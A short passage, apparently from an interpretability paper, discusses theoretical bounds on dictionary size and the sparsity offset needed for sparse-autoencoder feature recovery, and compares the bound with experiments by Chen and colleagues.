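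The required dictionary is also very large. With three equally strong features per input, and ignoring smaller terms, the number of latents must grow at least as fast as n^2.5, where n is the number of features. For 256 features, that is over a million. Chen and colleagues' experiments succeeded with only 2,048 latents, so the bound is far from tight.

The theorem still requires a choice of sparsity, because the fixed offset sets the firing rate. Recovery is guaranteed only if the offset lies in a range that depends on the number of features and the spread of their strengths, and nobody knows either quantity for a language model.
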